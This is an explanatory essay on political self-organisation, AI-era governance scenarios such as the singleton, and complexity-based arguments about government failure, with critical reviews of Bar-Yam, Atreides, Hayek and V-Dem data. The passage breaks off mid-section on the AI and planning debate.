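# Peaceful futures with advanced AI and the political self-organisation of complex societies

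## What is meant by a peaceful AI future and by political self-organisation?

In 2022 a team from two Cambridge research centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, described Meraki, an imagined world in 2045. According to CSER's summary, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Core Central, a supercomputer buried in Antarctica, directs a near-worldwide network of AI systems that handle administration, and most people hardly notice it in their daily lives. A United Nations agency staffed by humans and AI avatars checks that Core Central takes account of values from many cultures.

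Meraki belongs to a body of writing about futures in which advanced AI exists, no great war has broken out, and people have reorganised political life. Three claims recur in this writing, often together, but each needs its own evidence.

AI could support political institutions or undermine them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that very capable AI could do damage in two ways. It might give the state such powers of surveillance and control that the state becomes a "despotic Leviathan" (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state). Or it might spread so fast among firms and private groups that the state loses its legitimacy and can no longer govern, becoming an "absent Leviathan". The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) grants that AI may bring superabundance and unprecedented freedom, but writes about what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely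 and very bad outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

Another claim is that present institutions cannot cope with the complexity of society or keep people safe. Bar-Yam (2002), in *Complexity rising*, argues that human life has been growing more complex and that this growth accompanies sweeping changes in how civilisation is built. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, draw the political conclusion that bureaucracies assume a predictable, slowly changing world that has largely gone. *Living Cognitive Society* (2016) makes the same criticism of the international bodies set up after the Second World War, citing "a clear perception" that they are failing. That perception is some evidence of discontent, but it is not a measurement of failure.

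The last claim is that other forms of collective organisation could do better. According to *Social complexity*, a page from Bar-Yam's New England Complex Systems Institute, distributed and networked institutions can perform more complex tasks than strict hierarchies can. Even if existing governments are failing, it does not follow that the alternatives would do better, and AI might supply what existing governments lack.

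### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Like a versatile office worker, it could do the accounts, draft a letter to the planning authority and learn a new computer system within a week. People disagree about where the threshold lies. Bullock and colleagues start with a very demanding definition, AI that equals or exceeds humans at all decision-making tasks. They then settle on "Expert AGI", a level from an earlier framework, which requires a system to match the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. A system that outdoes most lawyers and programmers but cannot chair a difficult meeting might well reach the Expert level, but it would fail the stricter definition.

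Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A chess program that beats the world champion has this kind of advantage, but only in chess. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume that superintelligence will arrive this century, and acknowledge that they do not offer sufficient evidence for this. They ask what good policy would look like if it did arrive. This is a legitimate approach as long as the conclusions are presented as depending on that assumption.

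A scenario is a consistent account of how the future could go, whose writer does not claim it is the most likely one. Meraki is an example. It took second prize in the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, which asked for believable and internally consistent worlds but let entrants depart from the most probable course of events. Publishing a scenario does not amount to recommending it either. The institute, a non-profit concerned mostly with catastrophic risks, says in a note to its podcast on the entries, *Imagine a World*, that it does not endorse their ideas.

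A political institution, such as a parliament, a court or a parish council, is a lasting set of rules and offices through which a group makes and enforces collective decisions. Some proposals would drop the requirement that institutions last. Veitas and Weinbaum, for example, want institutions without any persistent identity, so that none can preserve itself after its purpose has gone.

A hierarchy is an organisation in which decisions pass down from a few people at the top. In a ministry, for example, the minister decides, the departments turn the decision into instructions, and the clerk at the counter applies them. Veitas and Weinbaum use the same example and put the citizen at the very bottom, below the clerk. They add that a shock which disables the top of a hierarchy may paralyse everything underneath.

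Self-organisation is order that arises from the interactions of the parts, without a central controller. Heylighen's *The Science of Self-Organization and Adaptivity* defines it as "the spontaneous creation of a globally coherent pattern out of local interactions". People at a bus stop form a queue because each newcomer stands behind the last. In a market, buyers and sellers bargain in pairs, and a going price emerges that none of them chose. Veitas and Weinbaum's favourite example is open-source software, which volunteers write and anyone may copy and change. An informal group of eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 about half of the world's web servers ran it.

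Apache is a success, but it is less purely self-organised than it looks. In most open-source projects, a few maintainers decide which contributions go into the official version, so there is a small hierarchy within the self-organised project. Any ministry would likewise stop working without the informal arrangements its clerks make among themselves. Most real organisations combine hierarchy and self-organisation, so the useful question is which of the two is mainly responsible for what they achieve.

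Self-organised order need not be good, either. Traffic jams and bank runs both arise from local interactions with nobody in charge. Heylighen notes that self-organised patterns tend to resist disturbance because they are spread over many parts. This is useful in a computer network, but it can also make a blood feud hard to end.

### Two meanings of peace

Peace researchers distinguish negative peace, the absence of war, from positive peace, a just and stable order in which people can count on their safety and their rights. The ground rules of the Future of Life Institute's competition include negative peace: by 2045 there have been "no major wars", and the United States, the European Union and China maintain a steady, if uneasy, balance of power.

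Hobbes thought peace required more than the absence of fighting. Writing during the English Civil War, he held that people without effective government are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because they live in continual fear of violent death. He proposed that citizens obey the state in return for its protection. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022), which recounts this argument, observes that such a state benefits from reminding its citizens of the danger, since without it the state has little to offer in exchange for obedience. The state could therefore have a reason to keep its people afraid even if it had prevented war for a century.

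A future defined only by the absence of war could still be a well-run tyranny. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power in the age of AI, sorts societies by how stable they are and how much room they leave for aspiration. Two of its four types are highly stable. In "Surviving not Thriving", life is orderly and predictable, but power is concentrated and opportunity is scarce. In "High Potential", power is balanced and opportunity is broad. The paper compares "High Potential" to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor, where liberty survives between the fear of state repression and the fear of violence. Both types could go without a war indefinitely.

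### One power at the top, or several

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. In a multipolar world, such as today's, several powers exist and none can dictate to the rest.

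Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers more than a centralised world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would count, and so would a world whose advanced cultures had all come to hold the same fundamental values. He also imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people keep the code and can check on one another, outsiders do better by joining, and it spreads to everyone. Such a world is self-organised, because its order comes from its members' dealings with each other and not from a central authority. It is also a singleton if the code is strict enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world.

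The opposite combination is familiar from today's world, which has close to two hundred states with no higher authority over them and a hierarchy of ministries inside each. The number of powers at the top is therefore a separate question from how order comes about, and all four combinations are conceivable.

| | Order through hierarchy | Order through self-organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A world government that rules through ministries | A moral code that people everywhere keep and enforce on one another (Bostrom) |
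| Multipolar world | Today's states, each with its own ministries | Overlapping voluntary coalitions in place of states (Veitas and Weinbaum) |

Some arrangements are mixed here too. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leaves the inhabitants to their own pursuits. Meraki resembles this. CSER calls it a paradox that human society in Meraki is becoming more centralised and yet in many ways more decentralised than ever. The paradox mostly disappears when the two questions are considered separately, because one hub gives directives at the top while largely autonomous regional systems and local movements do much of the organising underneath. Whether Meraki is a singleton depends on whether any state could still refuse Core Central and get away with it.

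Veitas and Weinbaum's world is harder to classify than the table suggests. In their proposal, which they call distributed social governance, territorial states give way to fluid coalitions of people and machines that share a worldview, and members join and leave as they please. They argue that a world government is infeasible because it would only add another layer of control to the existing hierarchies. But they also want a common platform that keeps the whole system running and safeguards its abundance. Supporting that platform is necessary, and only cooperation beyond that is voluntary. If the other coalitions could stop any coalition that tried to wreck the platform, everywhere and every time, the arrangement would start to look like a singleton in Bostrom's wide sense. If they couldn't, it is hard to see what would keep the platform safe.

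Some authors combine the question of how order arises with the question of how many powers are at the top. In the 2026 workshop paper *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue sorts futures into singleton, multipolar and "ecosystem" scenarios and holds that nearly all conceivable situations converge on these. An ecosystem here is a network in which AI systems, people and firms depend on one another. This term describes how order arises, whereas the other two refer to the number of powers at the top. Inoue's singleton is also narrower than Bostrom's because it must be a single AI system, or the organisation that controls one, with a monopoly of overwhelming intelligence. This definition leaves out Bostrom's moral code and allows self-organisation only as a rival to the singleton.

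The confusion makes arguments seem to prove more than they do. If hierarchies cannot cope with complexity, that is an argument against a world ministry, but not against other kinds of worldwide coordination. And even if only worldwide coordination can end arms races, it does not follow that orders must come from above.

### Where the ideas come from

The oldest root is cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations, which took shape in the 1940s. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby contributed the law of requisite variety, the principle that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are situations that call for different ones. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, applied cybernetics to companies and then, in the early 1970s, to the nationalised industries of Chile. Beer was working for a government and hoped to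 make it more capable, but later writers took the same theory as a reason to do without governments of the usual kind.

In Brussels, Heylighen and others developed the idea of a "global brain", in which people and computers connected by the internet come to work like a nervous system for the planet. Distributed social governance grew out of this research. *Cognitive Development of the Web* (2015) compares humanity's collective thought today to that of an infant, who has reflexes and perceptions but no distinct wishes yet, and presents distributed governance as the next phase. The paper concedes that society will not pass through the stages of a human childhood. This makes the analogy a much weaker prediction, because it relied on a child's known path to adulthood to identify the "next" phase.

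*Self-organizing systems* (Gershenson, 2025) surveys uses of the concept of self-organisation in physics, biology, robotics, linguistics, urbanism and philosophy, among other fields. This breadth is part of the concept's appeal, but also a reason for care. Magnets align without a controller, but applying a result about magnets to taxpayers requires further argument, because taxpayers can lie about their income.

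The rest came from scenario work on the long-term outcomes of AI. In his note on the singleton, Bostrom wrote up informal remarks that he had published in 2002. He supposes that some powerful technology exists and then asks which political orders become possible, a method that is still typical. Inoue acknowledges that much of this scenario work appeared in books and interviews without peer review, and that its scenarios are thought experiments for which "empirical validation is impossible by definition". The scenarios can still show that a future is coherent, or that two ideas thought to be inseparable can be separated.

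### AI in late 2026

In March 2025 Bullock and colleagues described AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, as showing some early promise, and cited a model that had scored 49% on a test of real software engineering. That description is badly out of date as of October 2026. The leading systems work for hours without supervision, developers run them in large groups, and people openly disagree about whether AGI already exists, which is unsurprising because definitions of it differ so widely. The ability to work for long periods and in groups matters more for government than exam scores do, because much of a ministry's work consists of long procedures that involve many people. The political uses that Inoue lists are modest by comparison: a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who ran in 2024 with a chatbot called VIC, a Japanese party that used machine learning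 to explain its policies to individual voters, and an Albanian "minister" built on a language model. A capable model also doesn't guarantee that a government office will act on its output effectively. Bullock and colleagues recount a field evaluation in which a fraud-detection model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

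## Why are governments said to fail when society becomes too complex?

Writers on complexity argue that a central government could be honest, rich and well staffed and still fail, because society presents it with more kinds of situation than the people at the top can handle. This is a more serious problem than bad management, such as a tax department ignoring correct warnings, which better procedures might fix. The mathematics behind the argument is simple and mostly sound, but it is much less clear that the argument describes any actual state.

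### Ashby's law

The argument starts from Ashby's law of requisite variety. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) illustrates the law with an industrial robot that installs screws. If there are four types of screw, the robot must tell them apart and handle each one differently. If the factory adds two more types, the robot needs six responses. A robot with only four will get some screws wrong, however fast and precise it is. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) quotes Ashby's slogan, "variety destroys variety", which means that a varied set of responses cancels out varied disturbances.

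Under the law, situations count as different only if they need different responses. Two types of screw that take the same tool and the same number of turns count as one. Having enough responses is necessary but doesn't guarantee success, because a controller can still use them wrongly. Ten situations and ten responses can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and the controller may fail even with all the responses it needs if only one pairing is right. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) gives this figure and concludes that deciding what to do is usually far more complex than either the situation or the range of possible actions.

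### Complexity in bits

To compare governments with their tasks, one needs a unit. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam define the complexity of a behaviour as the length of its description, which depends on how many behaviours were possible:

C = log₂ N

Here N is the number of possible behaviours and C is the complexity in bits. A light bulb that is either on or off has N = 2, so C = 1 bit. The robot with four responses has 2 bits, and the robot with six has about 2.6. An official who faces a hundred situations, each needing its own response, has a task of about 6.6 bits. If the rulebook allows only ten actions, the official's range of actions has about 3.3 bits, which is too few for the task. Strictly, log₂ N is an upper limit, because a code that gives common behaviours shorter descriptions can use fewer bits on average. The logarithm is convenient because the bits of independent choices add up. Two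 light bulbs have four joint states, which is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a possible behaviour. Answering a multiple-choice question with four options takes only 2 bits, but writing a program that passes any multiple-choice test is very hard because the programmer doesn't know which questions will come up. Similarly, deciding whether to close a particular school takes one bit, but running a school system means getting that decision right for any school in any year.

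A single number cannot capture a system's complexity, because complexity depends on the scale of observation. A gas takes longer to describe molecule by molecule than a human body made of the same molecules, since the gas molecules could be almost anywhere. But an observer across the room can describe the gas with little more than its temperature and pressure, while the person is walking about and talking. Bar-Yam's complexity profile therefore plots complexity against scale, where scale is the number of parts acting together. The profile of a gas is very high at the smallest scale and drops almost at once. A cannonball's profile is low and flat, because a few numbers describe the motion of the whole and of every atom in it. The human profile declines gradually, with activity at every scale from molecules to limbs.

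Under the multi-scale version of Ashby's law, a system must be at least as complex as its task at every scale relevant to the task. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam use this to explain why a large army with few distinct manoeuvres wins in an open field but struggles in a jungle, where guerrillas can do many different small things at once. In health care, a vaccination campaign is large in scale but simple, because nearly everyone gets the same treatment. Managing individual patients' cases is much more complex and happens at a smaller scale. An organisation built for vaccination will probably be poor at this casework, even with the same staff.

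### The sum rule

Reorganising a fixed group of people cannot make it more complex at every scale, because doing so moves complexity from one scale to another and leaves the total unchanged. *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (Bar-Yam, Lynch and Bar-Yam, 2018) gives a formula for the simple case in which people coordinate perfectly within their teams and teams do not coordinate with each other. The table applies the formula to eight people, each with eight possible behaviours, or 3 bits of choice. The complexity at a scale of *n* people is the number of bits in all behaviours that involve at least *n* people.

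| How the eight people work | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scales 3 and 4, each | Scales 5 to 8, each | Total over all scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| In four fixed pairs | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| One team of four, four people alone | 15 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| In full lockstep | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 |

A pair makes one choice together, so it has 3 bits where two independent people would have 6. Those 3 bits count at scale 1 and again at scale 2, so the pair still contributes 6 to the total across scales. In general, a team of k people has 3 bits that count at every scale from 1 to k, so it contributes 3k, or 3 per member, whatever its size.

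If eight people can each do eight different things, then working independently they can combine those actions in more than sixteen million ways (2 to the power 24). But to lift a piano they must act in lockstep, which limits the group to eight actions, including the lift. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe the same tradeoff in a factory, whose workers can make many copies of one car on an assembly line or a few each of many different goods.

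The total stays at 24 only if the people and what each of them can do stay fixed. A factory that hires workers or buys machines can gain at several scales at once. Even two people starting to talk can break the condition, because what they say to each other is a new behaviour. States constantly break it by hiring staff, training them and buying computers. The sum rule therefore limits only what a government can gain by reorganising the people and abilities it already has.

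The mathematics is also less settled outside the simple case of separate teams. Real people belong to several groups at once and coordinate imperfectly. Bar-Yam and colleagues report that in the more general theory, complexity can be negative at some scales, which is hard to reconcile with Ashby's law. For their purposes, they assume that this does not happen. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) presented what its abstract calls the first formalism to exhibit the multi-scale law, for one class of profiles. Writers had by then been applying the idea to civilisations for about twenty years.

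### Why a hierarchy might fail

Suppose the eight people guard a dyke. There are sixteen kinds of flood, and each requires all eight people to do a particular job together, so the task needs 4 bits at scale 8. Acting in lockstep, the group has only 3 bits at that scale and can handle at most eight kinds of flood. Reorganising won't help, because the group's 24 bits spread over eight scales give 3 bits at each. If everyone trains until they have sixteen behaviours, the group has the 4 bits it needs. But somebody still has to recognise the flood and give the order. If the leader can tell only eight kinds apart, the group will still fail to handle half of the floods, even though every member knows all sixteen jobs.

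Bar-Yam considers an idealised hierarchy in which colleagues never coordinate directly. If two workers want to do something together, the request goes up to the boss they share and comes back down as an order. Coordination across the whole organisation must therefore pass through the person at the top, whose words and actions have to reflect every effect that one part has on another. He concludes that a hierarchy can amplify the scale of that person's behaviour, but the coordinated behaviour of the whole can be no more complex than that person.

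In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's more careful version of this conclusion, a hierarchy must fail when matching its largest-scale behaviour to its environment requires more complex decisions than any individual or committee at the top can make. Adding staff or powers doesn't help, because neither improves the judgement of the people making those decisions.

Hierarchical governments begin to fail when the behaviour of society as a whole becomes too intricate for the people at the top to represent. A varied population alone doesn't cause this, though the claim is often read that way. Each layer of management condenses information on its way up and adds detail to instructions on their way down, so a ministry with ten thousand clerks can do ten thousand different things in an afternoon. According to Bar-Yam, more varied work at the bottom leads only to more layers and fewer subordinates per manager.

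Sideways connections can avoid this problem. A brain does things far more complex than any of its neurons can, and no neuron is in charge. Similarly, cities can copy each other's successful policies without waiting for the national government to notice them, which may produce a national pattern more sophisticated than any one city government could have designed. But the sum rule applies to networks too, so connections that are too strong lead to groupthink because everyone copies everyone else, while connections that are too weak allow little coordination.

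### Bar-Yam's reading of history

Bar-Yam thinks human societies crossed the threshold during the twentieth century. In his account, ancient empires did simple things on a large scale. One commander could direct many soldiers or slaves because they all did much the same thing. Work then became more varied, and hierarchies grew more layers. The industrial revolution added coal, oil and gas, which let people act on a large scale without thousands of them repeating the same movement, and complexity rose at all scales together. Eventually the behaviour of whole societies became more complex than a single human being, and central control stopped working.

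He points to three signs of this: more democratic systems replaced dictatorships in Central and South America, the Soviet bloc broke up and turned to markets, and Western corporations laid off middle managers and handed decisions to teams.

His best example is the food supply of a big city. Hundreds or thousands of supermarkets and up to tens of thousands of restaurants all have different needs, and their many suppliers have different vehicles and storage. A market and its network of traders feed the city every day without anyone directing the whole system. A central planner would have to reduce the problem to a few products in a few shops and would still get the deliveries wrong, roughly as shoppers in communist countries experienced.

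Bar-Yam illustrates his argument with schematic curves, but he doesn't measure the complexity of the Soviet economy, or of a corporation before and after it dismissed its managers. He comes closest to measuring the human limit when he estimates that a film of an entire lifetime would fill about a million CD-ROMs, which he takes as the most that one person could communicate to another. He gives no corresponding figure for what running a country demands, so we can't tell from his figures whether it exceeds that limit.

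The three cases also differ in strength as evidence. Planned economies fit the argument well, since central planners did try to direct the movement of millions of goods, and the shortages are well documented. But the countries that gave up planning kept their ministries, police forces and tax offices. The failure was in the central allocation of goods, which most governments do not attempt. The dictatorships are weaker evidence because their fall has other possible causes, such as debt crises in Latin America and Moscow's unwillingness to send troops in 1989. For corporations, Bar-Yam asserts that dismissing middle managers changed production little, but gives no figures.

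He is more modest about politics than some of those who cite him. He writes that no individual can understand a civilisation more complex than an individual, so it would be unwise to argue for particular social policies from general considerations. That warning must also apply to arguments for replacing the state.

### Atreides and the limits of the human mind

Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, reaches a similar diagnosis from psychology. When a problem exceeds what he calls people's cognitive bandwidth, the limited amount they can hold in mind, they fall back on cognitive biases. These mental shortcuts helped their ancestors react to predators but work badly in a legislature. Governments try to correct for bias by adding procedures, but this makes the system more complex, so officials rely on their biases even more. Hiring consultants only passes the work to people with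 the same limits, who may care more about their fee than about solving the problem.

His most vivid example is the US tariff schedule, which was 4,334 pages long in 2022. He adds that bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000 pages, and that the south-western states have allocated more water from the Colorado River than flows down it.

The tariff schedule is odd evidence for his case, because nobody has to hold all 4,334 pages in mind. A bicycle importer looks up bicycles, and so does the customs officer. The schedule is long because it gives a great many goods their own rates, and under Ashby's law a controller needs a large stock of distinct responses. It's fair to ask whether so many goods should have separate rates and how much of the length is due to lobbyists, but length alone doesn't show that anyone has lost control. The bills are a better example, because legislators vote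 on the whole text and few can have read a thousand pages of it. The states that shared the river had allocated 15 million acre-feet a year, more than it carried on average, but that mismatch was easy to understand, so the river is a worse example. A more likely explanation than complexity is that no state wanted to give up its share.

Atreides proposes AGI as the remedy. He argues that it could expand its own mind to fit the problem, which would let it study a whole body of law at once, find the loopholes and advise the government on closing them. People would still make the decisions. He thinks it "absolutely critical" that governments seek and adopt this advice, and sees extinction as the alternative.

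He is also the chief operating officer of AGI Laboratory, a Seattle company, and refers to AGI systems "currently being prepared at our own lab". He is therefore urging governments to adopt the kind of product his company is developing. This doesn't refute him, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence, and there is hardly any. He suggests that different systems could test one another, but reports no trial comparing one with ordinary civil servants. His definition of AGI requires consciousness, free will and emotional experience, although his argument calls only for bandwidth. He writes that, by this definition, the major technology companies, which are his larger competitors, are the least likely to produce AGI.

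He also allows that groups of people can already reach a kind of superintelligence if they work together in ways that reduce bias. If so, a government isn't limited to what one mind can do. He quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek as saying that no single mind ever has the data for a whole society, but this doesn't obviously imply that a larger mind should be put at the centre. Bar-Yam doubted that a computer could allocate a country's oil, partly because getting all the data in and the instructions out would often be impossible. That objection to using AI for central control applies however clever the machine is.

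### How real governments differ from the model

The proof about hierarchies applies to an organisation where all coordination goes through the boss. No state works like that, since governments delegate and federate, and their officials talk to each other directly. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say that no type of hierarchy is better than any other in general. The United States needs a federal government with enough power to deal with national problems, but not so much that policies cannot be suited to local differences. Their rule of thumb is that people should decide together about things that depend on each other and separately about the rest.

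They illustrate the rule with an example about lifting sofas. Four people can each lift 100 pounds, and two sofas weigh 200 pounds each. The four are two pairs of friends, and each person can coordinate only with her own friend. If each pair takes a sofa, both sofas move. If the friends in each pair go to different sofas, neither sofa moves, although the group's combined strength is the same. Some failures of government may be of this kind. The euro area, for instance, sets monetary policy for all its members together while each country makes most of its own fiscal policy, and many economists have blamed this mismatch for the area's troubles. In the United States, cities often resemble one another more than they resemble the countryside of their own state, which suggests moving some decisions from the states to local governments. These are arguments for redistributing responsibilities between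 levels of government, not for abolishing government.

Delegation cannot help with a task that is complex and also needs the whole country to act as one, because such a task can't be divided. Allocating all the goods in an economy was one such task. Critics of the state seldom name others, though doing so would strengthen their case a good deal.

Governments also ignore most of what happens, often rightly. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) uses the example of rain falling on a surface. A roof doesn't need a separate response to each drop. Similarly, a speed limit applies to every driver, whatever the reason for the journey. Bar-Yam (2016), in *From Big Data To Important Information*, argues that the largest-scale information about a system is the most important for anyone who wants to influence it, and that finer detail matters only where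 the task requires it. He was writing about scientists with too much data, but his argument applies equally to ministers.

The complexity of governing is therefore partly a political choice. We have to decide what a government is for before we can count the situations that call for different responses. A state that pays every pensioner the same amount needs very few distinct responses, while one that promises to assess each pensioner's circumstances needs a great many. If the second state is overwhelmed, it can hire more assessors, hand the assessments to towns, or promise less. Citizens may dislike all three options, and equal treatment can be cruel to people with unusual needs, but these are ordinary political trade-offs.

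Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam admit that they have not precisely calculated the complexity profile of any of their examples, which include armies, health systems and the euro area. Nobody appears to have done so for a state. They argue that rough estimates are enough when the mismatch in complexity is large. This is reasonable if there is evidence of the mismatch other than the failure itself, as there was with Soviet planning, where one could count the goods and the planners. But the usual evidence that society has become too complex for today's governments is that they are failing, which is what complexity was supposed to explain.

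Complexity can be measured in small cases. Gershenson reports a study of traffic lights that adjust themselves to passing cars, in which researchers compared the complexity of the lights with that of the traffic. The lights performed at or close to the theoretical best at every traffic density, and they fell furthest short of it at the densities where the traffic was more complex than they were. This supports the theory, but the study compared the lights with ones that didn't adapt, so it doesn't show how they compare with a central system that does. Gershenson also measures complexity differently. His formula gives the highest complexity somewhere between order and disorder, whereas log₂ N is highest for pure disorder. Two researchers using different measures could therefore rank the same pair of governments in opposite orders and each be correct by their own definition.

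Even a perfect measurement would not prove that complexity caused a government to fail, because Ashby's law sets only the minimum variety a government needs. A government below that minimum will fail at some task, but one above it may still fail for lack of money, honesty, any wish to succeed or, as in the tax department, a procedure for acting on what it knew. Anyone who blames complexity has to rule out these other causes in each case.

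Bar-Yam and colleagues also apply the theory to a society of wholly independent individuals and find that such a society cannot last. In a drought, nobody could organise pipes to bring water from elsewhere. If some members formed a gang or a trading network, the rest could not act at the same scale to stop them, and the new structure would stay. Bar-Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most anarchists do not propose such a society. The theory cannot show which replacement for central control would work, so Veitas and Weinbaum's coalitions, and polycentric governance generally, would need separate evidence.

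### Is democratic decline a sign of overload?

Democracy has been declining, as one might expect if governments were losing their grip. The most comprehensive figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Democracy is deteriorating in 44 countries, up from 12 in 2005, and improving in 18. Six of the ten countries newly listed as declining are in Europe and North America.

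These figures pose a problem for Bar-Yam's history. He took the fall of dictatorships as a sign that rising complexity was making central control unworkable. Complexity has presumably kept rising since he wrote, yet power has been moving back towards the centre. Nord and colleagues find that democracy for the average citizen of the world has returned to its 1978 level, and that the gains of the wave of democratisation that began in Portugal in 1974 are almost gone. The decline is smaller if countries are counted equally instead of by population. On that measure, the world is back to its 1995 level, and Eastern Europe has declined only slightly over the past decade. Bar-Yam could also reply that an autocracy may leave its economy to markets and so avoid the planners' problem. Even so, the general movement away from central control that he described has not continued in politics.

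Nord and colleagues mostly record governments acting deliberately against their opponents. Of the 44 governments in question, 32 have censored the media and 30 have repressed civil society. A government that can silence newspapers across a whole country still has a good deal of control. A defender of the overload theory might still read these figures as support for it, since it is possible that elected governments can no longer cope and that disappointed voters accept a strongman who promises to get things done.

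The United States is the most prominent case. For the first time in over fifty years, Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy. They describe a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, and their measure of the legislature's power to constrain the executive fell by a third in 2025 alone, while the electoral side of democracy remained stable. But Congress has struggled with thousand-page bills for far longer than that. Complexity that builds up over decades does not easily explain a sudden fall within one year, unless Congress crossed some threshold, and anyone making that argument would have to show where the threshold lay.

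Comparing countries does not obviously support the theory either. Denmark, Sweden and Norway have the highest scores for liberal democracy, and all three are rich, highly specialised societies whose governments attempt a great deal. Afghanistan, Eritrea and Sudan have some of the lowest scores. If complexity alone weakened democracy, we would expect something closer to the reverse. The comparison is crude, since wealth may protect a democracy while complexity strains it.

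Overload could still be one cause among several. We cannot tell from how a government dismantles checks on its power why people voted for it or failed to resist. V-Dem's index is also the wrong measure of overload, because it rates elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive, and a government can score well on all of these while its hospitals and courts fall years behind. A proper test would need figures from many countries on how many decisions reach central government and how long they wait there, starting well before democracy began to decline.

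## Would advanced AI let central governments cope with complexity?

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that hierarchies are limited by the judgement of the people at the top. That limit comes from human brains, so a government with advanced AI might not have it.

People can certainly process only a little information at a time. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second. The language models it describes could already take in hundreds of pages at once, and in some cases a couple of thousand. A minister who reads a two-page summary of ten thousand case files misses nearly everything in them. A system that reads all ten thousand and compares each with the rest doesn't need the summary, and it can send a different instruction to every office. The state would keep its ministries, but how much its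 leaders can take in would no longer limit what it could do.

This is a serious objection to the claim that complexity has made central government obsolete. It depends on whether the information can reach the centre at all, which economists were debating long before useful computers existed.

### The debate over socialist planning

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not allocate its resources sensibly. A planner with a stock of steel has to choose between a bridge and a thousand tractors. Under private ownership, the price of steel reflects what other users would pay for it. If the state owns all the steelworks and factories, nobody trades steel, so no such price can form. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, raising them where there was a shortage and lowering them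 where there was a surplus.

According to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023), socialists have been saying since the 1930s that planning would become more feasible as computing power improved. The claim about AI is a version of this argument. The argument's age doesn't refute it, since computers did improve enormously, but it suggests that computing power may not have been the main obstacle to planning.

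Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the main obstacle to central planning was lack of knowledge. If one mind had all the facts about resources and wants, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic, but no mind ever has them all. Hayek did not object to planning in general, since everybody who runs a business plans. He asked whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should each plan their own part, and thought the answer depended on which arrangement made fuller use of what people know.

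Hayek granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows of a steamer about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle this week. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central board, because statisticians have to combine things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be crucial to a decision. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek thought the economy kept running because people made new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another failed to deliver. Some of this knowledge, which economists now call tacit, is also hard to put into words. A good baker can feel that the dough needs another ten minutes, but might struggle to write down how she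 can tell.

People making local decisions still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices gave them enough information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin without knowing why.

Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek's essay as a case for decentralisation in general, of which markets are one form. Only the part about local knowledge carries over to government. A head teacher knows her local circumstances as well as any shipper does, but she can't learn from a price how badly the school across town needs a physics teacher, so somebody has to compare the two schools in another way. Leaving every decision to the person on the spot therefore works less well in a school system than in the tin trade.

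AI weakens some parts of Hayek's argument more than others. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information is held from where people or machines process it. The information behind collective decisions is almost always spread across the population, while the processing can be anywhere from fully central to fully distributed. More computing power helps with processing, but it helps a centre use dispersed information only if that information can be sent to it. Hayek's point about statistics is somewhat weaker when a centre can read every record, because it has less need to aggregate them, but his point about knowledge that is never recorded still holds.

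### When does AI move decisions to the centre?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig try to state the conditions exactly by imagining a chain of cafés with a headquarters and two local managers. Everyone puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Whoever owns the premises and ovens has a stronger position if negotiations break down, and so has more reason to make that effort. Central ownership makes it easier to coordinate the cafés, while local ownership gives the managers a better incentive.

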